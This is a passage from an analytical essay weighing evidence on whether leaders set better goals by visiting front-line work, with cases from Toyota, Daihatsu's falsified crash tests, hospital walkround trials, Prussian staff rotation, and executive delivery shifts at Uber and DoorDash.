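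Toyota also commissioned an outside panel, led by the former US transport secretary Rodney Slater. The panel's report, *A Road Forward* (Slater, Augustine and colleagues, 2011), concluded that the causes went beyond growth and that Toyota had kept too much control in Japan. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker can pull an andon cord to slow or stop production when something is wrong. But the panel found that when outsiders complained about safety, Toyota often took too long to pull "a metaphorical andon cord" (Michigan Public, 2011). The company had at first met complaints with scepticism and defensiveness.

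On a fair reading of the panel's findings, Toyota's mistake was failing to apply go-and-see to customers abroad. But the practice offers little protection if people abandon it when a company grows quickly, which is when a large company most needs it.

Toyoda's remedy is also limited, because an executive on a test drive is unlikely to encounter a fault that affects one car in many thousands. Such a fault is much more likely to show up as a pattern in complaints from many drivers, which someone has to collect and read in an office. Slater and colleagues advised manufacturers to search complaints for worrying trends. It may be best to discover rare faults through reports and then visit to find out their cause.

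### Crash tests at Daihatsu

Daihatsu, a maker of small cars that Toyota owns outright, admitted in April 2023 that it had rigged side-collision tests. An independent committee found 174 irregularities, and Fortune (2023) reported that they involved 64 models. The earliest dated from 1989, and the irregularities became more frequent from 2014.

*調査報告書（概要版）*, the official summary of the committee's findings (Kaiami, Nishina and Nakayama, 2023), classifies 143 of the cases as false entries in test documents, 28 as tampering with cars or equipment and three as manipulation of the original data. In some tests, staff set off airbags with a timer because the unit that should have detected the crash was not ready. The committee found no sign that senior managers had ordered the cheating or knowingly tolerated it.

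Managers' distance from the work helps explain the falsified safety tests at Daihatsu. The Daihatsu Third-Party Committee's full report, *調査報告書* (2023), draws on interviews with 147 people and a survey that 3,642 employees answered. It describes a deep gulf between managers and the people doing the work. The committee saw almost no sign that managers went to the test staff to ask about their problems. Managers also knew little about certification testing, so staff saw no point in asking them for help. Kanji Nakayama, a committee member and former transport official, called the lack of go-and-see "a major cause", according to GoAuto's *Safety standards falsified at Daihatsu* (2024).

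Daihatsu's executives had also misjudged a goal by demanding very short development schedules with no slack, so delays in earlier stages left less time for the final safety tests. The leaders of the development division came mainly from body design, had little experience of other departments and assumed that cars would pass them. After errors in certification paperwork in 2019 and 2020, staff told meetings attended by the chairman, president and vice president that fully correcting the process would require a longer schedule. The company chose a partial correction and added two weeks. The committee thought that if executives had looked more closely at the work then, they might have discovered the missing checks.

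This case is more relevant to goal-setters than anything in the flying or nuclear studies, because executives misjudged what their staff could do in the time allowed. But it is a single case that investigators reconstructed afterwards, and they did not examine companies with equally distant managers where staff did not cheat. They also found other causes, including staff cuts, weak checks on test documents and harsh criticism of people who made mistakes. Above all, they blamed executives for pursuing short development times without guarding against misconduct.

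Visits alone might not have uncovered the cheating, since staff who feared a reprimand had reason to hide it. Executives may learn very little from visiting staff who are afraid of them. According to the IET, a professional body for engineers, investigators found a similar problem at Hino, Toyota's truck subsidiary, where engineers who falsified emissions data had not felt able to challenge their superiors.

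Some warning signs at Daihatsu were already in writing. In a 2014 staff survey on quality, many employees commented that schedules and costs came first. The results reached department heads but apparently not the division's leaders, so better reporting might have helped as much as more visits. The committee recommended that managers go to the workplace to hear employees' concerns, and that Daihatsu move more people between departments.

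### Slower production and managers' time

Manual production is expensive. Toyota brought one manual line back from its old plant in Brazil to make part of a van's transmission. Kawai told Toyota UK that it was 50% less efficient than a fully automated line, though he considered it vital for training. Keeping such lines small limits the loss, but also the number of people who can learn on them.

In 2014 Bloomberg raised a larger concern, that the spread of manual work, together with a three-year freeze on new car plants, could slow Toyota's sales growth in the near term and let General Motors and Volkswagen strengthen their position in markets such as China. Most of that risk probably came from the freeze, since a few manual workspaces would hardly affect the output of a company aiming to sell more than 10 million vehicles that year. But both policies reflected Toyoda's wish to put quality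 and efficiency ahead of growth, and Toyota was large enough to withstand a pause that might have ruined a smaller company.

Go-and-see mainly takes up senior people's time. At an average of 50 miles an hour, Yokoya's 53,000 miles would have taken more than 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Few decisions justify that much time, though those about the design of a vehicle that a company hopes to sell in the hundreds of thousands may. In 2011 Daihatsu merged fifteen development departments into two and cut many management posts, and the remaining managers became too busy to visit the people they supervised. To restore the visits, Daihatsu would have to reduce those managers' other duties or pay for more managers.

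## Hospital executives on the wards: a randomised trial

Daihatsu's investigators wanted managers to go to the workplace and listen to employees. Many hospitals already have a routine for this, called management by walking around, in which executives tour the wards to find problems they haven't heard about.

The practice came from the technology company Hewlett-Packard. It spread through hospitals after 2003, when a group of hospitals around Boston reported good results. *The evolving literature on safety WalkRounds* (Singer and Tucker, 2014), a review of 43 studies, reports that thousands of hospitals worldwide had adopted it by 2014, often calling it walkrounds or safety rounds.

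The same two researchers had already tested the practice in a randomised trial. In *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, Tucker and Singer (2013) found that nurses in the areas executives visited became slightly less inclined than other nurses to say that care was improving. The trial measured nurses' opinions and did not test anyone's skill or whether executives made better decisions after their visits.

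### How the programme worked

Tucker and Singer chose hospitals at random because those that volunteer for such a programme may be better run than others, or keener to see it succeed. They started with a random sample of 92 American hospitals, balanced by size and region, that were taking part in a survey of safety attitudes. They drew 24 at random for the programme and kept the other 68 as controls. The programme began in January 2005 and lasted 18 months.

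Executives focused on one area at a time, such as the emergency department, the intensive care unit or a surgical ward. Four executives, possibly including the chief executive and the heads of medicine and nursing, each spent 30 minutes to two hours there. Each watched a different person or task, so one might follow a nurse giving out medicines while another followed a doctor. Executives also held a safety forum in the area, an informal meeting where a larger group of staff talked about what was safe and unsafe in their work.

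At a debriefing afterwards, the executives, the area's manager, some of its staff and the hospital's patient safety officer listed the problems, chose which to tackle and decided who would be responsible for each. Staff and managers then worked on solutions, and the programme encouraged managers to tell staff what had changed. The cycle took about three months, after which the executives began again in another area.

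Most hospitals did roughly what the researchers had asked. Executives visited 91% of the treated areas, with an average of 3.4 visits per area, although only half the areas held a forum. Hospitals identified an average of 19 problems per area and acted on 11. But they usually completed only one cycle in each area, so the trial tested a short period of attention more than regular visits.

### A small fall in nurses' ratings

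Tucker and Singer surveyed nurses in 2004, before the programme, and again in 2006. The nurses rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including "We are getting fewer complaints about our work" and a statement that patient safety at the hospital was improving. In the treated areas, the average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69. In the control areas it stayed at 3.8.

Taken alone, the fall of 0.09 could easily be due to chance. The change in ratings between the two surveys varied widely from area to area (standard deviation 0.67), so the average change over 56 areas could be nearly 0.2 in either direction even if the programme had no effect.

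The main analysis instead compares the 56 treated areas with 138 control areas. It adjusts for the type of area; the hospital's size, finances and teaching status; and whether the area started with an unusually low rating. The last adjustment matters because low-rated areas tended to rise whether or not executives visited them. After these adjustments, treated areas did 0.17 points worse than control areas (standard error 0.08). The 95% confidence interval is about −0.33 to −0.01, which only just excludes zero.

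The adjustments nearly doubled the unadjusted gap of about 0.09 between the two groups, so the result depends partly on them. But Tucker and Singer report reaching the same conclusions with another common method of adjusting for the starting rating.

Accounts of the trial differ on whether 19 or 20 treated hospitals supplied data. Twenty hospitals supplied data on 58 areas, but the main analysis excluded two areas that lacked financial information. This probably removed one hospital, since an earlier working paper by Tucker and Singer, *A Randomized Field Study of a Leadership WalkRounds-Based Intervention* (2012), reports 56 areas in 19 hospitals.

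The effect is small, about 4.5% of the average rating, and nurses in the treated areas still agreed, on balance, that care was improving. The programme may have made them less optimistic, but the ratings do not show that care got worse.

### Which areas improved

Results varied widely between areas, from a fall of 2.25 points to a rise of 1.33. Ratings improved more in areas where a larger share of the problems solved were easy. They also improved more where a top executive was responsible for getting a larger share of the problems solved.

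The finding about easy problems comes from only 24 areas, in eight hospitals, that scored their problems. These hospitals rated each problem's severity from 1 to 10 and its likelihood from 1 to 3, then multiplied the two. They also rated how hard each problem would be to solve, and counted it as easy if they could fix it within 30 days. On one ward, newly diagnosed diabetic patients could not get insurers to pay for blood-glucose meters. This problem scored 20 out of a possible 30 and was moderately hard to solve. Staff on the same ward were keeping protective equipment on patients' overbed tables, which scored 5 and was easy to solve because the hospital only had to buy carts.

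Tucker and Singer overstate the size of both effects in their text. They write that an increase of one standard deviation (27 percentage points) in the share of easy problems went with a rise of a full point in the rating. In their table, a full point is the predicted difference between an area where all the solved problems were easy and one where none were, so an increase of 27 percentage points would go with a rise of about 0.27. They make the same mistake about executives' responsibility, where the text gives a rise of 0.79 but the table implies about 0.18. The corrected figures are still at least as large as the programme's average effect.

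Areas that solved more of their most serious problems did not have better ratings. But this was a weak test, because the average area had solved 88% of its top-scoring problems, which left little difference between areas to compare.

The researchers' explanation is that staff respond to action. On one ward, the medication room was too small for two nurses to prepare medicines at the same time. Executives and staff discussed the problem and agreed to move the medication room to a larger space. The chief operating officer said that anyone who saw the nurses at work would think, "Wait a minute, that is difficult for them." The ward's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7. The manager of an emergency department at another hospital spent the whole forum getting staff to score problems such as slow laboratory results, and left no time to discuss solutions. The department solved none of the problems, and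 its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0.

Swings like these can happen by chance when few people answer a survey, and only 903 nurses answered the second one, an average of fewer than five per area. Very high or very low ratings also tend to move back toward the average in the next survey. The five areas that fell most had started at an average of 4.1, and the five that rose most had started at 3.3.

A stronger objection to this explanation is that the share of problems an area acted on had almost no relation to the change in its rating (a correlation of 0.08). Some responses recorded as action may have been weak. One emergency department, for example, listed nine solutions that amounted to educating staff. But when the researchers had ten outside nurses judge the solutions, areas with better solutions did not have higher ratings either, although the nurses often disagreed with one another.

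The finding about executives' responsibility for solutions is easier to explain, because executives can pay for equipment and get other departments to change how they work. It also draws on all 58 areas. But the trial did not randomly assign areas to tackle easy problems or to put executives in charge of solutions. An area with a capable manager might have done both and improved anyway.

### Missing hospitals and missing safety records

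Four of the 24 programme hospitals did not finish. One went out of business, another changed owners, and two had heavy turnover among their senior managers. Twenty of the 68 control hospitals did not complete the second survey. In the first survey, the hospitals that left had given similar ratings to those that stayed, but losing hospitals after the random draw still weakens the comparison. The response rate also fell from 52% to 39%, and the nurses who answered in 2006 may have been unusually pleased or annoyed.

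Tucker and Singer relied on nurses' opinions of safety partly because hospitals would not share their records of safety incidents. Public data on deaths, readmissions and standards of care began to appear only after the study had started, and an analysis of them found no significant effect. Other research has linked nurses' views of safety to outcomes such as deaths and readmissions, so the ratings are some guide to care. But nurses who have just spent time listing hazards may judge their hospital more harshly even if nothing has changed.

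One hospital's safety officer said the programme could cause resentment because it made people more aware of problems, which became "a bone of contention" if no solution followed. Tucker likewise said in Harvard School of Public Health's press release, *'Management by Walking Around' programs in hospitals may do more harm than good* (2014), that the practice can backfire if managers "fail to meet" the expectations it raises. This explanation of the harm is plausible, but the trial did not measure what staff had expected.

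### Earlier studies of ward visits

Most published studies are more favourable. Of the 43 in Singer and Tucker's review, 33 reported benefits. They typically described one hospital, or a few, that had chosen to start the visits, and the people who ran the programme often wrote the report. Hospitals with disappointing results may not have written one.

A well-known early success shows how this can mislead. Frankel and colleagues followed seven hospitals that tried to introduce the visits. Only two carried them through, and staff ratings of safety rose significantly in both, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. The study did not report how ratings changed in the other five. The higher ratings may have come from the visits, or from the kind of management that can keep a demanding programme going for years.

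The earliest randomised trial of executive visits found no overall effect on nurses' attitudes to safety. Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, randomly divided 23 units of a Houston hospital into two groups. An executive visited the 11 units in one group three times, about four weeks apart, to ask staff what might harm patients and what would prevent it. Afterwards, nurses in the visited units gave safety an average score of 78.3 out of 100, compared with 77.9 in the other units.

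Nurses who had attended a session were more positive, averaging 81.0 compared with 74.9 for nurses in the control units who had not attended one. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the visits improve the attitudes of those who take part, but attendance was not randomised. Executives came only during the day, so night staff missed them, and nurses who already trusted management may have been more willing to attend. The executives had asked everyone present to tell two colleagues about the session, but this evidently did little to spread any benefit. Partly because of this trial, Tucker and Singer added a forum for larger groups.

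Singer and others later tried the visits in two units of a hospital for US military veterans. Staff views of safety worsened there compared with two control units, but four units are too few to support a firm conclusion.

In Britain, Benning and colleagues evaluated a large safety programme that included executive visits. In the first phase, they compared four hospitals in the programme with 18 controls. Only one of 11 changes in survey measures favoured the programme, according to *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care*, a review of attempts to transform health services. In the second phase, they compared nine hospitals in the programme with nine controls, and staff views of their organisation improved more in the controls. The programme had many parts, so neither result isolates the effect of the visits.

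A few positive findings go beyond general impressions. In a study of 49 hospitals, staff rated safety higher in units where at least 60% of staff had been on a round, but only 7.4% of units reached that level. In a radiology department whose own leaders made the visits, the average time between serious safety events doubled. The leaders also redesigned ten processes, which often took several attempts. They knew the work and kept returning to the same department, which may explain why they got further than executives who moved from ward to ward. But the radiology study had no control group, so other changes in the department could explain the improvement.

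### Research since 2015

No later randomised trial of executives' ward visits appears to exist. *Impact of leadership walkarounds on operational, cultural and clinical outcomes* (Foster and Mazur, 2023) reviewed 12 studies, the latest from 2018 according to AONL's *Leadership walkarounds improve operational, cultural outcomes*. Most found better staff attitudes or smoother operations. Only one measured patients' health, and it found fewer urinary infections from catheters after the visits began.

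A recent study from Saudi Arabia is encouraging but has familiar weaknesses. *Changes in Patient Safety Culture Alongside Leadership WalkRounds in Shaqra General Hospital* (Almohanna and Alharbi, 2026) compared staff surveys from 2023 and 2025, the second taken seven months after formal visits began in January 2025. The share of positive answers rose from 69% to 79%. But the hospital had also gone through accreditation and started another safety initiative, and there was no control group. The response rate also rose, from 37% to 68%, so the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. Almohanna, who coordinated the visits, and Alharbi acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of the visits.

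Their records do show how the hospital responded to the problems. Of 51 follow-up actions, the hospital classed 12 as strong, meaning changes to the system that do not rely on staff remembering a rule. It classed 32 as intermediate and seven as weak. Few earlier studies recorded follow-up actions, although doing so would help test whether visits succeed only when managers act on them.

### What the executives learned

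The main thing a ward visit can offer someone who sets a hospital's goals is a better idea of what staff can do and what gets in their way. Senior managers tend to think their hospitals are safer than front-line staff do, so they have something to learn. In a Singapore hospital, the usual methods of detecting errors had missed 73% of the problems raised on such visits.

The facts executives gather may be unrepresentative, though. Singer and Tucker's review found that staff most often mention equipment, supplies and buildings. They less often raise poor communication between professions, which contributes to many medical errors but is more awkward to discuss in front of the boss. An executive could learn about problems such as broken bed wheels and still misjudge the ward's main dangers.

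Some executives also listen poorly. In interviews at two teaching hospitals, senior leaders admitted that they often steered the conversation towards topics they had already chosen, and some thought they understood safety better than the staff. *Walkrounds in practice*, by Martin, Ozieranski and colleagues, drew on 82 interviews in the English health service. Some executives had widened the visits to gather more kinds of information and valued them more as a result, but the visits had become a form of surveillance that alienated staff and gave executives unreliable insights. Beil-Hildebrand's *The implications of management by walking about* (2006), a six-month field study in a German hospital, found that managers used the visits to control staff, who responded with cynicism. Executives who trust what they hear on such visits could set worse goals than those who know they are out of touch.

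None of the controlled studies tested executives' judgement. Van Dusseldorp, Hamers and colleagues (2014) came closer in *Patient Safety Policy in Long-Term Care*, a plan to study whether board members of Dutch care organisations use the early warnings they pick up on visits.

Tucker and Singer could have used their records for a more direct test. Their spreadsheet recorded how long each problem should take to solve (30 days, 90 days or six months) and the date when the hospital finished. Comparing the two would show how well each group had judged what was feasible, and whether its estimates improved from one cycle to the next. Because the groups included ward staff as well as executives, isolating the executives' judgment would require separate estimates from each executive, ideally from some who had visited the ward and some who had not.

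### Executives' time and the cost of repairs

Visits to one area take only two to eight hours of executive time in total, with four executives each spending 30 minutes to two hours. The forum, debriefing and follow-up take additional time. Covering a whole hospital takes much longer, especially if the benefits reach only staff who meet an executive in person. Night shifts would need their own visits.

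In the trial, the cost of acting on what staff said ranged from under $500, for a privacy coating on one window, to $150,000 or more, for hiring several people to move patients around the hospital. Higher total spending on solutions was not associated with better ratings, but the researchers had to estimate the spending because hospitals had not tracked it. Singer and Tucker found no study that had collected data on the financial costs and benefits of such a programme.

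They advise hospitals to first build up their ability to solve problems, or to begin with one or two units. Executives who are unwilling to listen and follow up may do better not to visit. A hospital that already has a long list of known hazards could also use the executives' time to fix those, since more visits would mostly add to the list.

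## Rotation between headquarters and the line

Under rotation, people who direct work also hold posts in which they do it or lead those who do. Executives on a ward visit, by contrast, watch other people work and then return to their offices. A posting may last years, as it did for Prussian staff officers, or only an hour or two, as it can when office staff at the delivery company DoorDash take food to customers.

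Nobody seems to have tested whether people set better goals after moving between headquarters and the line. The evidence is mainly historians' views of one army, employees' ratings of their own skills, and companies' accounts of what they fixed.

### The Prussian General Staff

The General Staff was a body of officers who planned campaigns and advised commanders, first in the Prussian army and later in the German one. It was responsible for the movement, quartering and mobilisation of troops and for warfare in general, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Großer Generalstab 1918*. Its officers therefore set goals for armies that other people led and fought in.

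*General Staff Officers part 1* describes how officers joined the German General Staff before 1914. They began their careers in the regiments. An officer could sit the War Academy's entrance examination only after he had held a commission for three years and his regimental commander had reported on his experience, expertise and health. The few graduates who won a place on the General Staff then alternated between staff posts and service with troops. An officer might work on mobilisation plans in Berlin, command a company, and then return to staff work as the staff officer of a division.

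Rotation was meant to keep plans realistic. An officer who had recently commanded a company knew how far tired men could march in a day and how long they took to cross a river, so he was less likely to plan something impossible. Rotation was also meant to spread the staff's methods through the army. Helmuth von Moltke, who took charge of the General Staff in 1857, preferred orders that stated an aim and left the means to subordinates. Such orders work best when the people who write them and the people who receive them have had similar training and experience.

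War made the exchange harder to keep up. The British army similarly required officers to return to their regiments after each staff appointment. In 1903 the war secretary, St John Brodrick, told Parliament that this was "not always found practicable" during the South African War, which had ended the year before, but that the army was now enforcing the rule strictly (Hansard, 1903). The German army had even more reason to keep staff officers at their desks in the two world wars, because it expanded much faster than it could train new ones. Toyota's go-and-see rule weakened under similar pressure while the company was growing quickly.

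Trevor Dupuy, in *A Genius for War* (1977), argued that the General Staff made military competence routine, so that the army did not have to wait for a gifted general. He calculated that German ground troops inflicted casualties on British and American troops at a rate about 50% higher than they suffered. Other historians dispute his figures. Even if the figures are right, they cannot show how much alternating between staff and line posts contributed, because the General Staff also chose its members by competition and trained them intensively with war games and exercises.

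The German General Staff was less successful at judging what was feasible. Martin van Creveld, in *Supplying War* (1977), argued that the planners of Germany's 1914 offensive through Belgium into France paid too little attention to supply, and that the leading armies outran their railways. Many of these planners had served with troops. An officer who leads a company learns what 200 men can do, but he doesn't see the problems of supplying more than a million. Someone who sets goals for a very large organisation may likewise learn little about its main constraints from a post near the bottom.

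Staff officers could also extend headquarters' control over the units they joined. A corps' chief of staff reported directly to Berlin, and *General Staff Officers part 1* describes staff officers who often worked behind their commanders' backs. A commander in that position might hesitate to tell his staff officer about the unit's problems.

### What an employer learns by moving people

Companies often rotate staff to train them or to relieve boredom. *Job Rotation as a Learning Mechanism* (Ortega, 2001) argues that the employer also learns from rotation. It uses a mathematical model to compare a firm that moves people between jobs with one that keeps each person in the same job throughout their career.

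Suppose Anna runs a sales desk that earns 10 a month, and Ben runs a purchasing desk that earns 5. The firm cannot tell whether Anna is better than Ben or sales is more profitable than purchasing. After they swap jobs, purchasing earns 6 under Anna and sales earns 9 under Ben. Each desk earns 1 more under Anna than under Ben, but sales earns 4 more than purchasing whoever runs it, so the job accounts for 4 of the original gap of 5.

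If Anna had stayed in sales and Ben in purchasing, the firm would have learned more and more precisely how well each did that job, but nothing about how either would do in another. Ortega found that firms gain more from rotation when they start out less certain about their people and activities. A young firm, or one introducing new products, should therefore benefit more than one that has run the same departments for decades.

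Knowing which activities are profitable can help executives set goals, such as what the firm should expand, but they can get that information from the accounts. Ortega's argument is a reason to rotate subordinates, and it would hold even if the executives who set the goals never left headquarters.

*The Adoption of Job Rotation* (Eriksson and Ortega, 2006) compared this explanation with two others: that rotation makes employees more versatile, and that it keeps them from getting bored. The study combined a survey of Danish private firms with employment records. According to the paper's 2003 draft, the survey went to 3,150 firms with more than 20 employees and produced 1,605 usable responses. About 20% of the firms rotated their hourly paid workers, but only about 6% rotated salaried staff, a group that included managers.

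In the published paper, Eriksson and Ortega rejected the explanation that firms rotate employees to relieve boredom. They found support for the idea that rotation makes employees more versatile, and stronger support for the idea that it helps employers learn about them. Rotation was more common in firms that spent more on training, grew faster, recruited from all over the country or had employees with shorter average service. Most of these firms would have had a lot to learn about their staff.

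In the draft, by contrast, Eriksson and Ortega found little support for learning by the employer and no link with length of service. They also found rotation more common in firms with more levels of hierarchy, the opposite of the published result. The results evidently depend a good deal on how the data are analysed. In both versions, they examined which firms adopt rotation and did not test whether it improves anyone's work.

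### Finance staff who moved every two years

Campion, Cheraskin and Stevens (1994), in *Career-Related Antecedents and Outcomes of Job Rotation*, studied 255 finance employees of the drug company Eli Lilly, including 26 executives and 70 managers. On average, these employees changed their job title or department without a promotion every 2.3 years. Most moves were within finance, for example from accounting to treasury, and very few involved a new location. The study is therefore more relevant to broadening specialists than to sending people from headquarters to the line.

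The researchers asked employees to rate how far rotation generally improved 19 kinds of knowledge and skill, on a scale from 1 to 5, but did not test anyone's skills. The average rating was above the midpoint for 17 of the 19. Among the 13 in the main analysis, knowledge of company policies and procedures scored highest, at 3.97. Planning and organising, probably the closest of these skills to setting goals, scored lowest, at 3.16.

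Employees who moved more often were promoted somewhat faster (a correlation of 0.37). But the company tended to rotate its better performers, who might have risen quickly anyway, and it may have favoured people who were willing to move.

The employees also rated possible benefits and costs:

| Effect of rotation | Average agreement (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Wider network of contacts | 4.53 |
| Better understanding of strategy | 3.83 |
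| More time spent learning the job | 4.19 |
| More mistakes while learning | 4.19 |
| More work for the department losing the employee | 3.89 |
| Less specialisation | 3.80 |

The company expected jobs to be vacant between moves, so it cut every department's budget by 3% to reflect the salaries it would not have to pay. Other employees had to cover the vacant jobs. Executives complained that people moved too fast, and Campion and colleagues suspected that the company could not slow the moves down without revealing how short of staff it was.

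One executive described a problem that matters especially to goal-setters: "People often do not have to implement their own plans." A manager who sets a three-year target and moves after two may learn what is feasible in another department but never see how the target turned out. Longer postings would reduce this problem. The executives in the study preferred to move about every three and a half years, while accountants, analysts and other professionals preferred about every two.

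Later research gives only modest support to rotation. Mlekus and Maier (2021) pooled 56 studies of rotation between jobs or between tasks in *More Hype Than Substance*. Moving between jobs was more strongly linked to learning and organisational performance than switching tasks was. But the links with performance were stronger in studies that used subjective measures, so some of the apparent benefit may reflect people's good opinion of rotation. They concluded that the evidence does not fully support many of the expectations people have of the practice.

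### The Uber chief executive's trips

Some executives keep their own posts but occasionally work shifts in the lowest-paid jobs their companies depend on. The Wall Street Journal's *What Happened When Uber's CEO Started Driving for Uber* (2023) describes one case in detail, based largely on interviews with Uber's executives.

When the US economy reopened in 2021 after the Covid lockdowns, passengers returned to Uber faster than drivers did. The chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, set aside $250 million for bonuses to attract drivers. That June, the head of driver operations, Carrol Chang, gave Uber's leaders a four-hour, 227-slide presentation on drivers' grievances and asked them to drive passengers and deliver food themselves. The following weekend, Khosrowshahi delivered meals in San Francisco on an electric bike. In September 2022 he began driving passengers too, under the name Dave K.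 By April 2023 he had made nearly 100 trips and deliveries.

Khosrowshahi spent weekends delivering, then wrote up the faults he had found, with screenshots, and assigned them to staff. He had struggled to sign up because drivers and couriers had different procedures, so Uber combined them. When he tapped a new order during a delivery, the app replaced his current directions, so Uber made it queue new orders. Other executives found faults too. The product head, Sachin Kansal, discovered that sunlight on a phone's screen made the map's arrows hard to see, which had never come up when he tested maps in the office.

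One of the most important changes owed less to Khosrowshahi's driving, which sped it up but did not start it. Most drivers could not see a passenger's destination or the estimated pay before accepting a trip, because Uber feared that they would avoid some neighbourhoods. Uber began lifting this restriction in a few markets in July 2022, two months before he carried his first passenger. He then rejected some trips, lost the right to see destinations, and found this so frustrating that he asked his team to extend the change to all US drivers sooner.

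Uber could have learned much of this from its drivers. Vice objected that they had been complaining about hidden pay and destinations for more than a decade. After Kansal forgot a customer's mango lassi, Uber added a reminder about drinks to the app. Vice noted that an executive who forgets a drink can have the app redesigned, while an ordinary driver gets a bad rating and no tip.

The shifts changed the app, and there is some evidence that they also changed Khosrowshahi's judgement about how to reach his goals. By his own account, Uber had once believed it could attract drivers with money and the rest would take care of itself, but after making deliveries he realised that it had to change how it built its product. Chang already knew that bonuses were only a short-term fix, though, so a chief executive who listened to her closely might have reached the same view without making deliveries.

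The shortage of drivers also came before Khosrowshahi's shifts. He said he had not driven earlier because drivers had always been plentiful, and he told the Journal that the shortage had forced Uber to re-examine every assumption. Fortune (2023) repeated the quotation but attributed the re-examination to his driving instead of the shortage.

Uber's share of the US ride market rose from 62% in early 2020 to 74% in 2023, at the expense of its competitor Lyft. Uber's bonuses and its pool of food couriers probably helped, so the rise is weak evidence that the shifts worked. Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer said he had carried passengers every New Year's Eve since the company began. Yet Lyft was slower than Uber to introduce the features that drivers wanted, which suggests that a leader can do the work regularly without changing the company's priorities.

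Pay remained in dispute. Bruce Schaller, a former New York City transport official, said that companies like Uber are friendly to drivers when they need them and adjust when they have a surplus. An executive can learn from a shift what low pay feels like for an evening, but not how much of each fare the company should give up.

### DoorDash's delivery rule

DoorDash applies the idea to almost all of its office staff. Its founders made all the deliveries themselves when they started the company in 2013. In 2015 they turned the practice into a formal programme called WeDash (Prashad, 2022, *How WeDash became the flagship employee program for DoorDash*, company blog).

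DoorDash suspended the programme during the pandemic and announced that it would return in January 2022. ABC7's *DoorDash is requiring every employee, from engineers to CEO* describes an engineer's long post on Blind, a site where verified employees write anonymously, complaining about the monthly deliveries. According to Newser, the engineer, who earned $400,000, wrote "I didn't sign up for this". Newser also relayed a report that the company would track participation in the programme as part of staff evaluations. The Independent reported that dozens of other DoorDash employees defended the programme on Blind. The company said that the complaint did not reflect the views of its staff in general.

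DoorDash had a lighter rule, which Durbin and Chea (2023) described for the Associated Press in *Your next DoorDash delivery could be brought to you*. Salaried employees in the United States, Canada and Australia had to make at least four deliveries a year, though the company encouraged them to deliver monthly. They could make the deliveries during working hours and keep the money they earned. Employees who could not drive could visit restaurants or work in the call centre instead.

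The rule costs the company little. Andy Fang, the co-founder and technology chief, worked for 51 minutes one afternoon when he set out to collect two orders. At that rate, four deliveries a year would take less than two hours. For an engineer who earns $400,000 and works 2,000 hours a year, that is about $340 in pay. Monthly deliveries would cost about three times as much. These estimates exclude the time staff spend reporting and fixing the problems they find.

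Fang credited the programme with several improvements. While on the East Coast, he scheduled a delivery shift for his return to California, and the app set it three hours off because it used the wrong time zone. He got the fault fixed. Feedback from other employees led to a feature that gives drivers orders along a route they already plan to take. These examples come from the company, which has not published how many problems staff reported or what share it solved.

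Elizabeth Bitter, a driver in Colorado, had not heard of the programme but had noticed that the app was getting easier to use. She was relieved that it no longer required a survey after every delivery. She said she felt better knowing that the people she worked for had tried the job. Denise Rousseau, a professor of organisational behaviour, thought that leaders sent a strong message by spending their own time on the programme. That could improve relations with drivers even if the leaders learned nothing.

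DoorDash has continued the programme. Cody Aughney, the vice president responsible for drivers and logistics, was still delivering about once a month in late 2025, and the company also used the shifts to test new features, according to KarunaNews' *Why DoorDash Executives Moonlight As Delivery Workers* (2025). By March 2026 an employee's video about the rule had spread online. She said staff at every level still had to make four deliveries a year, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *DoorDash corporate employee just revealed a bizarre policy*.

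In September 2026 DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million to settle an investigation into whether it had underpaid delivery workers in New York City or paid them late, according to CBS News' *DoorDash reaches $131.5 million settlement with NYC over delivery worker pay*. More than $115 million of this was for over 260,000 workers. The city had found that the company's pay system left out some of the time workers spent waiting for orders or completing trips, according to Novaknown's *DoorDash Counted the Delivery, Not All the Work. NYC Sent the Bill* (2026). Human Resources Director's *DoorDash to pay US$131.5m over delivery worker pay breaches* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it had "screwed up".

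The delivery rule was in force for years while this was going on, and thousands of employees had waited for orders themselves, but their shifts did not prevent the problem. The rule was meant to improve the service, not to audit pay, so this does not make it useless. A salaried employee has little reason to check whether the app counted every minute of waiting. Anyone who did check would see only their own payments, and would need many workers' records to find the pattern. The settlement lets the city inspect the company's pay data for three years, which is a better way to catch this kind of error.

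### Faults and anecdotes

A few shifts are enough to find some kinds of problem. One delivery can show that an app handles time zones wrongly, because the same fault will affect anyone who crosses a time zone. An executive with the authority to have the fault fixed doesn't need a representative sample. Most of the improvements that Uber and DoorDash describe fix problems of this kind. They concern how people do the work, and seldom whether the company is pursuing the right goal.

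Shifts are a much less reliable guide to how common a problem is or how much it matters. When the app sent Fang to the wrong address for a restaurant, he said the same thing might be happening at many others, and wanted to find out why. He sensibly treated the error as something to investigate. The company could then use its records to find out how many addresses were wrong.

The risk is that a memorable encounter will shape policy without such a check. Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, also drives for the company. Rogelberg, in *Lyft CEO David Risher is still a driver for the company*, reports that Risher learned from driving that a passenger could lose their job for being even a minute late. The Business Index's *Lyft CEO Still Drives Because One Late Minute Can Cost A Rider* (2026) says that this one ride led to a new pricing feature, although its summary of the story gives the delay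 as ten minutes. Lyft cannot tell from a single passenger how many people would pay more for a punctual ride or prefer a cheaper one, though plenty of passengers may share the worry and the feature may be a good one.

Working a shift can reveal a real grievance without showing what a fix will do. On shift, Khosrowshahi encountered "tip baiting", in which customers promise a large tip to get quick service and then reduce it after the delivery. In some places Uber stopped customers from lowering tips. Customers then tipped less overall, because they did not want to be stuck with a large tip if the food did not arrive. Uber could learn this only from a trial with many customers.

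Executives also experience the job differently from people who depend on it. Fang earned $15.50 in his 51 minutes, or about $18 an hour, close to the usual rate for the company's drivers in San Francisco. His executive pay in 2022 was $2.79 million. He could not learn from an hour of deliveries what it is like to cover rent and car repairs from a driver's income, or to work through a month with few orders. Fang acknowledged limits to what he could understand, and also consulted a council of drivers.

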